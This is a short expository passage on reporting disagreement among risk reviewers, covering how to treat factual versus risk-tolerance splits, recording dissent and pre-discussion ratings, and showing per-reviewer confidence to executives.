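The right response depends on the kind of disagreement. More evidence can help if reviewers disagree about a fact. If they disagree about how much risk is tolerable, another test won't help, and the decision-maker has to set the standard. If one reviewer lacked access to a document the others had read, the organisers should provide it and ask for a new rating before reporting anything.

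The dissenter should write or approve the account of their objection, since the majority may make it sound weaker than it is. The report should also include the ratings from before the discussion. If the dissenter's rating rose from 20% to 70%, the decision-maker would want to know whether the dissenter was persuaded by new evidence or gave in after a long meeting.

Executives may have little technical background, and in 2025 Barrett and colleagues recommended showing them confidence visually where possible. A chart with one dot per reviewer would show the split that a single bar at 70% would hide. A chart can't explain the announced drill, so the reasons still have to be given in words. Organisers can check that the decision-maker has understood them by asking for an explanation of the dissenter's objection before the decision is signed.
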